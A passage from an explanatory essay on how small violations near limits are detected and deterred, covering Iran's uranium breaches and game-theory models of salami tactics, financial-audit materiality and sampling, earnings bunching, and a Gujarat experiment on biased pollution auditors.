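Detection was close to certain, so even a modest penalty should have deterred a small breach. But the United States had already imposed its heaviest economic penalty while Iran was complying. Iran would face those sanctions whether or not it exceeded the 300 kg cap, so it had little reason to stay below it. The Europeans could still restore UN sanctions, but doing so would have destroyed the agreement they were trying to save.

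### Schelling and the slices of salami

The phrase "salami tactics" goes back at least to the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of Hungary's Communists, boasted of having defeated rival parties by getting them to cut off ever larger parts of themselves, like slices of salami. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he imagines a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and his parents never have a clear moment to punish him.

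Schelling described two ways of exploiting this difficulty. An intruder can start with a trespass too small to provoke a reaction and gradually enlarge it, without presenting the challenge that the defender has promised to meet. It can also probe, and pretend the trespass was accidental if it meets resistance. The heavy-water overruns of 2016 could have been probes, although nothing shows that they were. Iran could not have passed off its 2019 breaches as accidents, because its president had announced them.

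Maass's *Salami Tactics* gives a narrower definition for international politics. The two sides must be lasting rivals. One of them changes the situation without the other's consent, keeps the change too small to provoke major retaliation, and may do it again. The rival must then either accept the new situation or start a confrontation to reverse it.

In Maass's model, the rival accepts a change if retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it could expect to save. A simple version of this is

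r(v + w) < c,

where v is what the rival loses from this step, w is what it expects to lose from later steps if it does nothing, r is the chance that retaliation prevents both losses, and c is the cost of retaliating. Suppose that each step costs the rival 1, retaliation costs 4 and works half the time. A rival that thinks the first step is the last has only 0.5 to gain by retaliating, so it accepts the loss. If it expects nine more steps, it has 5 to gain and should retaliate. The same small act can justify opposite responses depending on what the rival thinks will follow.

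Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive:

- Retaliation would be costly for the rival.
- The rival is unlikely to be able to reverse the change.
- The change is cheap to make.
- The aggressor can calm the rival's fear of further steps.
- The first step opens the way to further gains.

Iran's breaches fit some of these conditions well. A military response would have had serious drawbacks, and Iran already had the centrifuges and the uranium. But the early steps were reversible, and Iran publicised its next steps to worry the other parties, whereas an aggressor seizing territory piece by piece would try to keep others from worrying about what came next. In 2019 Iran seems to have wanted the other parties to react, preferably by easing sanctions, which makes its first breaches closer to bargaining than to Maass's salami tactics. The results were similar, though, because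 each unanswered step left Iran with a more advanced programme from which to take the next.

Maass uses the model to interpret two cases, the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine. He also cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by taking it than by threatening someone into giving it up. This comparison covers only successful gains, so it does not show how often either method fails.

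### When matching each step is not enough

Schelling thought that small steps could also help the defender. A threat to go to war over a minor trespass is hard to believe, but a defender who divides the threat into small parts can carry out the first few to show that the rest will follow. *Escalating games* (Dubovik and Parakhonyak, 2018) shows that this approach can fail if the defender never does more than match the violation.

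Their example starts with two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect fully. Mutual cooperation pays each player 0. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 2 and the other gets −5. If both defect, each gets −3. Let δ again be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If one defection leads to mutual defection forever, the defector gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later round. Defection therefore does not pay if

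2 − 3δ/(1 − δ) ≤ 0,

or δ ≥ 2/5. Two players who care enough about the future can cooperate.

Now the players get a third option, slight defection. Each cell below gives your payoff first and your rival's second.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects slightly | Rival defects fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | −5, 2 |
| You defect slightly | 1, −2 | −1, −1 | −4, 1 |
| You defect fully | 2, −5 | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

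If the rival can answer slight defection only with slight defection, perhaps because its legislature would not approve anything stronger, then defecting slightly gains you 1 now and loses you 1 in every later round. It is worth doing if 1 − δ/(1 − δ) > 0, or δ < 1/2. Once both sides are defecting slightly, moving to full defection raises your payoff from −1 to 1 for one round, then lowers it from −1 to −3 in every later round. This move is also worth making if δ < 1/2.

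So if δ is between 2/5 and 1/2, the players can cooperate in the first game but not in the second. At δ = 0.45, for example, defecting fully right away would leave you about 0.45 worse off overall than cooperating. Defecting slightly and then fully in the next round would leave you about 0.35 better off, even though you would both then be stuck in full conflict. Your rival would be about 4.9 worse off, and has the same incentive to defect first.

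A stronger response would prevent this. If the rival answered slight defection with permanent full defection, you would gain 1 and then lose 3 in every later round, which would benefit you only if δ was below 1/4. Going straight to full defection would still benefit you if δ was below 2/5, so the players could cooperate whenever δ was at least 2/5, as in the first game. But that punishment also hurts the rival, who would get −3 a round instead of −1 from matching you. A cartel that threatens a price war faces the same difficulty.

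The example depends on the payoffs for mutual slight defection. Slight defection brings half the one-off gain of full defection (1 instead of 2) but only a third of the lasting loss (1 instead of 3). If the lasting loss were also half as large (1.5), the condition for cooperation would still be δ ≥ 2/5 and the extra option would do no harm. The danger comes from small violations whose gain is unusually large relative to the damage a matching response would do.

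Dubovik and Parakhonyak prove a general version. For any δ below 1, however patient the players are, cooperation breaks down in a prisoner's dilemma with enough intermediate levels and suitable payoffs. The result covers players who start at some level short of full conflict and then match the worst action either side took in the previous round, so they never de-escalate. Cooperation also breaks down if a player may respond a fixed number of levels more harshly than the violation, although this probably takes more intermediate levels.

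In the game they construct for the proof, moving a small distance d towards full conflict brings a one-off gain proportional to d^(1−1/K), where K is at least 3. The lasting loss from a matching response is proportional to d. As d gets smaller, the gain shrinks more slowly than the loss, so a small enough step always pays. With the payoffs in the example, K is 3 and a step pays if

2d^(2/3) > 3dδ/(1 − δ).

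The players would need about 2,460 steps between full cooperation and full conflict for each step to be profitable at δ = 0.9, and more than three million at δ = 0.99. Other payoff functions might require fewer, but the theorem does not show that patient countries with only a few options should expect their agreements to collapse.

Escalation also stops if sufficiently patient players reach a level where the next step would cause a sudden large loss. If gains and losses both grow in proportion to the size of the violation, intermediate levels make no difference. It is not obvious whether either condition holds for the Iran deal, where one percentage point of enrichment matters much more at some levels than at others.

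James Friedman and Larry Samuelson showed in 1990 that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation even when small violations bring only small punishments. Their result is compatible with the theorem because the two use different measures of a small punishment. Friedman and Samuelson make the punishment proportional to the violator's gain, while Dubovik and Parakhonyak make it match the distance the violator moved. If a tiny step is very profitable, a punishment based on the gain will be large enough to deter it, but one that only matches the step will not.

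A government that wants to respond proportionately therefore has to decide what to measure. Iran's first breach exceeded a stockpile limit by 1.1% and added 80 grams of uranium-235. If the breach had persuaded Europe to restore oil sales, Iran could have gained billions of dollars. A response based on the amount of excess uranium would have been trivial compared with that gain. A response based on the possible gain would have required the Europeans to estimate what Iran hoped to achieve and to defend a severe penalty for a very small excess.

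### Short-changing a partner

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals that trade favours such as grooming. A partner can cheat by short-changing, which means returning slightly less than it received. In *Development of Cooperative Relationships through Increasing Investment* (1998), Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy for dealing with this, called raise-the-stakes. It makes a small investment at first, then follows three rules:

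- If the partner gave as much as you did in the last round, give one step more than you gave before.
- If the partner gave more than you did, give two steps more.
- If the partner gave less, give only what the partner gave.

Suppose one step is one unit, and each unit given takes 1 from the giver's payoff and adds 2 to the receiver's. Two players who raise the stakes and are both giving 5 units will give 6 in the next round, then 7, then 8. Now replace one with a player who always gives one unit less than it last received. In the first round this short-changer gives 4 and receives 6, so it earns 8 instead of the 6 it would have earned by playing fair. After two rounds it has earned 11 instead of 13, and after eight it has earned 35 instead of 76. The punishment never exceeds the shortfall, but cheating still fails because it reduces exchanges that would otherwise have kept growing.

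This protection disappears if the relationship ends after one round, or if neither side expects much growth. In *'Raise the Stakes' Evolves into a Defector* (1999), Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli objected that the strategy does not last once evolution can change the size of its first offer and later increases. Dubovik and Parakhonyak report similar results from related models, in which Wahl and Nowak, as well as Darwen and Yao, found full cooperation less likely to evolve when partners could choose intermediate levels of cooperation.

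Mistakes can also stop cooperation from growing. If two players who raise the stakes are both giving 5 and one accidentally gives 4, the other drops to 4 in the next round. The player who made the mistake goes up to 6, because it received more than it gave. They then alternate between 4 and 6, averaging 5 units, until another mistake occurs. A player who ignored one-unit shortfalls would avoid this, but a short-changer could exploit that tolerance.

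### The case for waiting

Levine and Ohanian (2024) argue in *When to Appease and When to Punish* that waiting can be better than punishing the first small step, because the defender often does not know whether the other side intends to go further. This qualifies the arguments so far, which seem to favor punishing that step hard.

In the model, a challenger can make a small attack and follow it with a larger one. An ordinary challenger weighs what it would gain and lose. A committed challenger makes the first attack regardless of the threatened punishment and then tries to withdraw, but sometimes cannot. The defender announces its punishments in advance and can later back out of them, but loses something by doing so.

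An ordinary challenger gains a from the first attack and 1 from the second, so the threat of a punishment worth a + 1 is enough to deter it from starting. The defender can threaten to punish after the first attack or after the second. The ordinary challenger stays out either way, so only committed challengers are punished. If the defender waits until the second attack, it does not have to punish committed challengers who have already withdrawn.

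Suppose that 20% of challengers are committed, half of those fail to withdraw, a is 0.5, and each unit of punishment reduces the defender's payoff by 0.5. Early punishment then reduces the payoff by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.15 on average. Waiting reduces it by half as much, because only half of the committed challengers are still attacking. Ignoring the first attack can then be a sign of strength, since the defender is relying on a threat that everyone believes.

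That changes if the challenger doubts the defender's resolve. In another version of the model, some defenders find punishment burdensome and secretly back out. A strong defender can then do better by punishing the first attack to show that it is not one of them. The challenger attacks to find out which kind of defender it faces, then tries to withdraw if the response is strong and continues if there is none. Early punishment limits the damage here, but the threat has already failed to prevent the first attack.

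Levine and Ohanian apply the model to several conflicts. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, met almost no response, and made no larger attack on Greece or the Greek part of the island in the following 49 years. Russia also met little resistance from the West when it took Crimea in 2014, and it invaded the rest of Ukraine eight years later. These examples show that some challengers stop after a limited gain and others go further, but they do not test the model, because Levine and Ohanian infer each country's type from what it did afterwards, which the defender could not have known at the time.

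In 2019 there was a reasonable case for waiting to see what Iran would do, because the breaches were small and reversible, and nobody outside Iran could be sure whether its leaders wanted sanctions relief, a weapon, or the option of building one. But the model has only two attacks, and the second is unmistakably larger, whereas a defender who faces a long series of steps can keep waiting for the serious one. Waiting also became more dangerous as the enrichment level rose, because Iran would need less time to finish a weapon if it decided to build one.

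### After the inspectors lost access

Waiting is useful only if the monitor can still see what the other side is doing. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Those obligations are Iran's inspection duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are separate from the limits in the 2015 deal. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

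The estimate of 440.9 kg dates from the day the attacks began. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The IAEA cannot say how much of the uranium is left or where it is. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to inspect it on the day Israel attacked. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

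The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and the war lasted until June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that a US-Iran memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a sanctions waiver. The two sides have not agreed on how to carry this out. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran still refuses to send the material abroad. On 12 November, President Trump said that the United States did not need a deal.

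On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto council action, so the council is unlikely to respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit but cannot discuss them while the United States is threatening further attacks.

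In its 13 November report, the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is thought to store its 20% and 60% enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that inspectors may fear Iran is moving some of this uranium to the uninspected enrichment plant. In 2019, inspectors could detect that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium was 2.2 kg over the limit. If Iran now removed that much from its 60% stock, they would have no current measurement to check the stock against.

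## Financial audits: how large an error auditors may leave uncorrected

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and an outside auditor has to check them. The auditor promises only that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", not that every figure is right. Some errors remain, either because the auditor missed them or because the auditor found them, told the managers and let them stand. When Iran first exceeded its uranium limit, the other parties were unsure how to respond to a small breach that everyone could see. Auditors face this problem every year and have detailed rules for it.

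For managers, the reward for shading is a higher reported profit, which can lift the share price or their own bonuses.

### Materiality and the running list of errors

An error is material if it would matter to someone relying on the accounts. The US Supreme Court's test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the fact significantly changed the "total mix" of information. That test is too vague to plan an audit around, so *Auditing Standard No. 11* requires auditors to turn it into a dollar amount. The standard was issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. A common starting point is 5% of profit before tax. If a company makes little or no profit, the auditor may use a smaller percentage of its revenue or assets.

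For a company with a profit of $100 million, an auditor might set materiality at $5 million. If it tested each account only for errors of that size, it could miss a $3 million error in unpaid customer invoices and another $3 million error in stock, leaving the accounts wrong by $6 million. The auditor therefore plans its tests around a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, which has to be low enough that all the missed and uncorrected errors together are unlikely to be material. For the invoices, it might be $2 million.

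The auditor also keeps a running list of errors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the list includes an estimate of the errors in unchecked items, based on those found in the sample. Managers get a chance to correct everything on the list, and the auditor then judges what is left, along with uncorrected errors from earlier years. If the total approaches $5 million, undiscovered errors could easily push it past that amount. The auditor then has to do more testing or make sure managers correct enough of the known errors.

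Managers can exploit the auditor's list of errors by choosing which ones to correct. Suppose the auditor finds errors that overstate profit by $3.5 million and others that understate it by $2.7 million. If the managers correct nothing, profit is too high by $0.8 million. If they correct only the understatements, it is too high by $3.5 million, which is still below materiality. The PCAOB gives selective correction as an example of management bias and tells auditors to find out why managers did not correct the other errors.

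Auditors leave "clearly trivial" errors off the list. The PCAOB says these errors must be of a smaller order of magnitude than the materiality threshold and inconsequential even when added together. An auditor who is unsure whether an error is clearly trivial has to list it. Many auditors pick a cut-off, perhaps $100,000 for this company, and ignore anything smaller.

In December 2026, *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors' treatment of misstatements* (Jha, 2026) reported new guidance from the PCAOB's staff, which says that some errors above the cut-off may still be clearly trivial, depending on their size, nature and circumstances. The guidance does not change the definition, but it may lead auditors to leave more errors off the list. Errors left off the list do not count towards the total, so they could add up to more than a trivial amount unnoticed unless auditors keep checking them in aggregate.

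### Staff Accounting Bulletin 99

Some companies came to treat the 5% rule of thumb as an allowance for deliberate errors. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, complained that they "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling". When asked about the errors, they answered that the amounts were immaterial, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

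The result was the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which sets out how the agency's staff interpret the law but is not a binding rule. It gives the example of a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4%, or 2 cents a share. Its managers and auditor accept the errors because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The staff disagree. They accept 5% as a first step but say that relying on it alone has no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

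Two cents a share can matter a lot. If the company really earned 50 cents and analysts had expected 51, reporting 52 turns a disappointment into a success. The staff list several circumstances in which a small error may be material, including when it:

- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- turns a loss into a profit
- masks a change in the trend of earnings
- keeps the company within the terms of a loan
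- raises the managers' pay
- conceals an illegal transaction.

Auditors have to judge errors one at a time and then together. A company that overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $50 million reports the right profit, but it still misleads investors about how much it sells. If the revenue error is material, the expense error does not cancel it. In other cases, no single error is material but the total is. Errors can also build up over time. A company that leaves out $3 million of costs every year stays under a $5 million annual limit, but after five years its balance sheet may be wrong by $15 million.

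The SEC's staff are strictest about deliberate errors. Managers who deliberately misstate a figure to improve reported earnings presumably expect investors to care about the difference, so their intent is evidence, though not conclusive, that the error is material. The staff also think investors would want to know if managers were routinely shifting profits by amounts just under a percentage threshold.

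A separate law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". This standard does not depend on materiality, so a deliberate error can be illegal even if it is too small to affect investors. An auditor who finds such a violation must make sure that the company's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) knows about it, unless it is clearly inconsequential. The staff are more lenient about insignificant mistakes made in the normal course of business, and do not expect a company to spend large sums correcting small errors.

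This makes shading riskier than it would be under a fixed 5% rule. A driver who knows that the police act at 35 mph can safely do 34, but a manager cannot be sure that a 4% overstatement is safe. However, managers can also use the circumstances to argue for tolerating errors above 5%, even though the bulletin was supposed to stop people from excusing errors below it. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often in several periods and by a large margin. The managers generally admitted that the errors were this large. These errors had come up in correspondence with the regulator, so they may be larger than usual.

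### Checking 150 invoices out of thousands

An auditor cannot check every invoice at a large company. One solution is monetary unit sampling, which Kenneth Stringer developed for his accounting firm with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University. It treats every dollar in an account as a separate item. The auditor picks dollars at random and checks the whole invoice each one belongs to, so a $100,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be checked as a $10,000 one.

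Let B be the recorded value of the account and M the amount by which it is too high, all of it in wholly fictitious invoices. A randomly chosen dollar is false with probability M/B. The chance that n such dollars miss every false invoice is

(1 − M/B)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nM/B).

For 95% confidence, the auditor wants this to be no more than 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, nM/B has to be about 3, which gives

n ≈ 3B/M.

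With $100 million of invoices and a tolerable misstatement of $2 million, the auditor needs to sample about 150 individual dollars. If all 150 belong to genuine invoices for the right amounts, the auditor accepts the account.

The same number of checks would be much less useful if every invoice had the same chance of selection. If 20 of 10,000 invoices were fictitious and worth $100,000 each, a random sample of 150 invoices would miss all 20 about 74% of the time. Selecting 150 individual dollars at random and checking the invoices that contain them would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time.

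Managers who want to add $2 million to the account could also inflate every invoice so that 2% of each recorded amount is false. If the auditor can establish the correct amount of each invoice exactly, perhaps by asking the customer, all 150 checks will show a 2% error, and the auditor can work out the total overstatement almost exactly.

| Total overstatement | Fictitious invoices: chance that all 150 checks miss them | Every invoice inflated: error in each of the 150 |
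|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5% | 2% |
| $1 million | 22% | 1% |
| $0.5 million | 47% | 0.5% |
| $0.2 million | 74% | 0.2% |

If a fraction t of each affected invoice is false, managers must tamper with M/t of recorded value to overstate the total by M, and the chance that the sample misses all of the affected invoices is (1 − M/(tB))ⁿ. For a $2 million overstatement, that chance is 5% when the invoices are wholly false and only 0.2% when they are half false. So managers are least likely to be caught if they put the overstatement into as few dollars of invoices as possible.

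The operator of a plutonium plant who wants to hide a removal should do the opposite and spread it over many months, because the inspector there checks every month but measures imprecisely. An auditor checks only a few invoices but measures those accurately, so someone hiding an error has to rely on that invoice not being checked.

HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, part of a manual for audit software, explains "tainting", the false share of an item's recorded value. Auditors use tainting to estimate how large the total error could be. With 150 checks and no errors, the upper limit on the total error is $2 million at 95% confidence. One wholly false invoice raises it to about $3.2 million, and the account fails. A sample of 150 allows almost no errors, even small ones, so an auditor who expects to find a few has to start with a larger sample.

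An account can also pass narrowly. In an example from HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, the auditor accepts an account whose upper limit of $28,702.70 is less than $300 below the tolerable misstatement of $29,000.

Newer methods let the auditor decide when to stop as the results come in. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) combines a statistical estimate with logical limits on the total error. If an auditor has checked items worth 40% of an account and found errors worth 1% of the account, the total error must be between 1%, if the remaining items are all correct, and 61%, if they are all entirely false. The statistical estimate narrows this range and remains valid no matter when the auditor stops.

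Monetary unit sampling is best at detecting overstatement. An invoice the company recorded at too low a value is less likely to be selected, and a debt it never recorded has no dollars to select. A company can make itself look more profitable by leaving out debts as well as by inventing sales, so the auditor has to look for unrecorded debts elsewhere, for example in payments made after the end of the year.

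### Estimates

Many figures in a company's accounts are predictions. A bank must estimate how many borrowers will not repay, and a manufacturer must decide whether an old factory has lost value. The PCAOB warned in 2025 that such estimates involve subjective assumptions and are open to management bias, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025). Auditors cannot confirm next year's unpaid bills the way they can confirm an invoice, by asking the customer.

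Auditors deal with this by accepting a range. Suppose our company's auditor expects customers to leave $10 million unpaid but considers anything from $7 million to $13 million reasonable. If the company records $7 million, its profit is $3 million higher than it would be under the auditor's best estimate, but the auditor adds nothing to the list of errors. If the company records $6 million, the auditor adds only $1 million, because the lowest reasonable figure is $7 million.

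Three estimates like this, all at the favourable end of their ranges, would raise profit by $9 million, nearly twice the materiality level, and the list would still be empty. Managers can get even more from a single estimate by moving it from one end of its range to the other. If the company recorded $13 million of expected losses last year and $7 million this year, while the auditor's best estimate stayed at $10 million, this year's profit would be $6 million too high. By recording a cautious figure last year, the managers created a reserve that they could release when they needed it.

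Auditors allow the most room for error in the figures that are hardest to measure. Under an accounting standard quoted in the SEC's bulletin, a deviation that would be material in an ordinary bill may be trivial in the estimated cost of a lawsuit. This is hard to avoid, since an auditor cannot fairly call an estimate wrong if equally careful people could have made it. But it means managers who want to shade their results will do it through estimates.

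The PCAOB requires auditors to look at estimates together. If each is reasonable but they all push profit in the same direction, the auditor must consider whether managers are biased. The auditor must also watch for estimates that move from one end of the reasonable range to the other between years. American petrol-pump inspectors use similar reasoning when the pumps at a station mostly err in the owner's favour.

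A one-sided pattern is weaker evidence here because a company's estimates are rarely independent. A manager who is sincerely optimistic about the economy will expect fewer unpaid bills, fewer empty shops and fewer warranty claims. Unlike a pump inspector, an auditor who finds such a pattern still has to judge whether it shows bias and whether the effect is material.

Auditors compare a company's past estimates with what later happened, which helps show whether the estimates are biased. If a company has underestimated its unpaid bills in each of the last six years, that is stronger evidence of bias than any single year could provide, just as plutonium inspectors learn more from a year of balances than from one month. Auditors also have an outside check that those inspectors often lack, because they can see how much customers actually failed to pay. However, this evidence arrives after investors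 have already relied on the accounts.

### Too few small losses

Researchers can also look for shading across thousands of companies without inspecting their books. If companies report honestly, about as many should report a small loss as a small profit, because nothing special happens to a business at zero. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that American companies reported unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in earnings from the previous year and unusually many small increases.

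This kind of pile-up on the favourable side of a line is called bunching, and researchers have used it to study pollution readings as well. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the companies into narrow groups by profit.
2. Use the groups further from zero to estimate how many companies should be in the groups next to it.
3. Compare this with the actual numbers.
4. Check whether the difference is too large to be chance.

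For example, a smooth curve might predict 200 companies with small losses and 220 with small profits, when the actual numbers are 130 and 290. Chance would typically move the first number by about 14, so a shortfall of 70 is very unlikely to be an accident. It suggests about 35% of the companies heading for a small loss found a way to report a small profit.

The method cannot identify those companies. Only 70 of the 290 small profits in the example are suspicious, so an investigator who accused all 290 companies would be wrong about three-quarters of the time. The method is good for finding out whether shading is common, and could help an auditor decide where to look harder, but it provides very weak evidence against any one company.

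Researchers dispute whether the gap reflects shading at all. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that researchers may have created it through scaling and sample selection. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers usually divide each company's profit by its market value. But investors tend to value a company less if it makes a loss. If one company earns $1 million and is worth $100 million, its scaled profit is 1%. If another loses $1 million and is worth only $40 million, its scaled loss is 2.5%. Scaling therefore moves small losses further from zero than profits of the same size, which can leave a gap just below zero even if every company reports honestly.

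Selection could have a similar effect. Researchers can include only companies for which they have all the necessary data, such as a share price at the start of the year. If companies with small losses lack such data more often than companies with small profits, the sample will contain too few small losses.

In 2014, Bjorn Jorgensen, Yong Gyu Lee and Steve Rock tested the objection by using companies' reported earnings per share, which avoids scaling by market value. They concluded that scaling and selection did not cause the gap. Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk also rejected the explanation in 2015. These replies make it hard to dismiss the gap as a statistical illusion, though Burgstahler was defending his own finding.

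Even a real gap can come from business decisions rather than false accounts. A manager who in November expects a small loss for the year can offer discounts to bring sales forward, or put off advertising until January. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found signs of unusual decisions like these among companies reporting small profits. He considered whether they were sensible responses to economic conditions, but thought the evidence fitted loss avoidance better. An auditor would find nothing to correct, because the sales happened and the company did not buy the advertising.

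A worldwide replication, *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (2021), found that companies that did not seem to manage their earnings also avoided reporting decreases. Either the usual signs of earnings management fail to identify many of the companies that do it, or something else contributes to the pattern. So the gap is good evidence that companies try to avoid small losses, but weaker evidence that auditors let them misstate their profits.

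### The thresholds auditors choose

Companies rarely know how much error their auditor will accept, and for a long time researchers didn't either. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, by Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, uses figures that auditors gave to the PCAOB. The auditors' thresholds were related to income, revenue and assets, and the weight of each depended on factors such as the company's performance, so auditors did not seem to be simply taking 5% of pretax profit.

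Choudhary and colleagues then worked out a normal range for materiality thresholds and compared each auditor's threshold with it. Auditors near the top of the range put in less effort. According to CII, an American association of large investors that interviewed Choudhary, the research also found that higher thresholds go with less reliable accounts.

A loose threshold could cause both results. Raising the tolerable misstatement from $2 million to $4 million cuts the sample in the invoice example from 150 to 75. A looser threshold also lets the auditor waive more corrections, which means allowing the company to leave known errors in. With materiality at $5 million, an auditor might waive $4 million of corrections, but at $3 million it would normally have to insist on some of them. The research does not prove that the threshold causes either result. An auditor under pressure to keep its fees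 down might both set a loose threshold and work carelessly, in which case a stricter threshold would not help much.

### Recent changes in oversight

American regulators have been relaxing some of their demands on audit firms. In September 2026 the PCAOB voted to ease QC 1000, its standard for how firms control the quality of their own work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the change in November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The SEC also plans to ease audit rules that followed the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that the plan puts at risk (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*), so they have a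 financial reason to oppose it.

Regulators are also reorganising how they investigate. The SEC has a new Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit to pursue accounting fraud and auditing misconduct (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026). *SEC has a new accounting enforcement unit. What should you do?* (Chambers, 2026) describes the unit's job as spotting when aggressive judgment becomes misleading disclosure. Accounting estimates leave room for that kind of shading. In November, the PCAOB divided its own enforcement staff into five specialist units (Umesh, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*, 2026).

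In August 2026 the PCAOB published inspection reports showing much better work by the four largest firms, which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvements "astonishing" and questions their cause. The results are hard to interpret because either better audits or more lenient inspections could produce them.

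*Financial restatements drop 18%* (Hood, 2026) reports that companies published 18% fewer restatements in 2025 than in 2024, continuing a long decline. A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already issued. The decline could mean that companies made fewer errors, or that managers and auditors judged more of the errors they found to be immaterial.

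## Pollution limits: readings that cluster just below the standard

Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Industrial companies in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their pollution auditors in the same way, and an experiment there tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers also had independent pollution readings, whereas studies of bunching in company profits have only the reported figures, which leaves room to argue about the cause.

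### Auditors who depend on the plant

From 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported the readings. The rules were strict on paper. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

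*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, but the visits and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

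The experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
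- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

### Why the readings clustered

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of that limit and only 7% were above it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

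The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the engineers' readings did not, which suggests that the auditors were lying. The auditors' readings could also have clustered there if plants cleaned up just enough to pass, or if the regulator chose a limit that most plants could only just meet, but in either case the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

An auditor who invents a passing figure could choose any number below 150. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one. A narrow pass may also be easier to defend, because emissions vary from day to day. If an inspector later measures 180, an auditor who reported 140 can blame normal variation much more plausibly than one who reported 40. Auditors also seem to have reported figures close to the limit for some very clean plants, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass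 was cheaper than measuring.

Day-to-day variation also means that a single disagreement between an auditor and an engineer proves little. But as with petrol pumps, errors that are mostly in the same direction suggest bias. Under the old system, the auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the engineers'. The accuracy bonus likewise depended on an auditor's average error across several pollutants.

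Across all the pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings at plants under the old system were within the limits. Auditors falsely reported a further 29% as within the limits. The new system reduced these false passes by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

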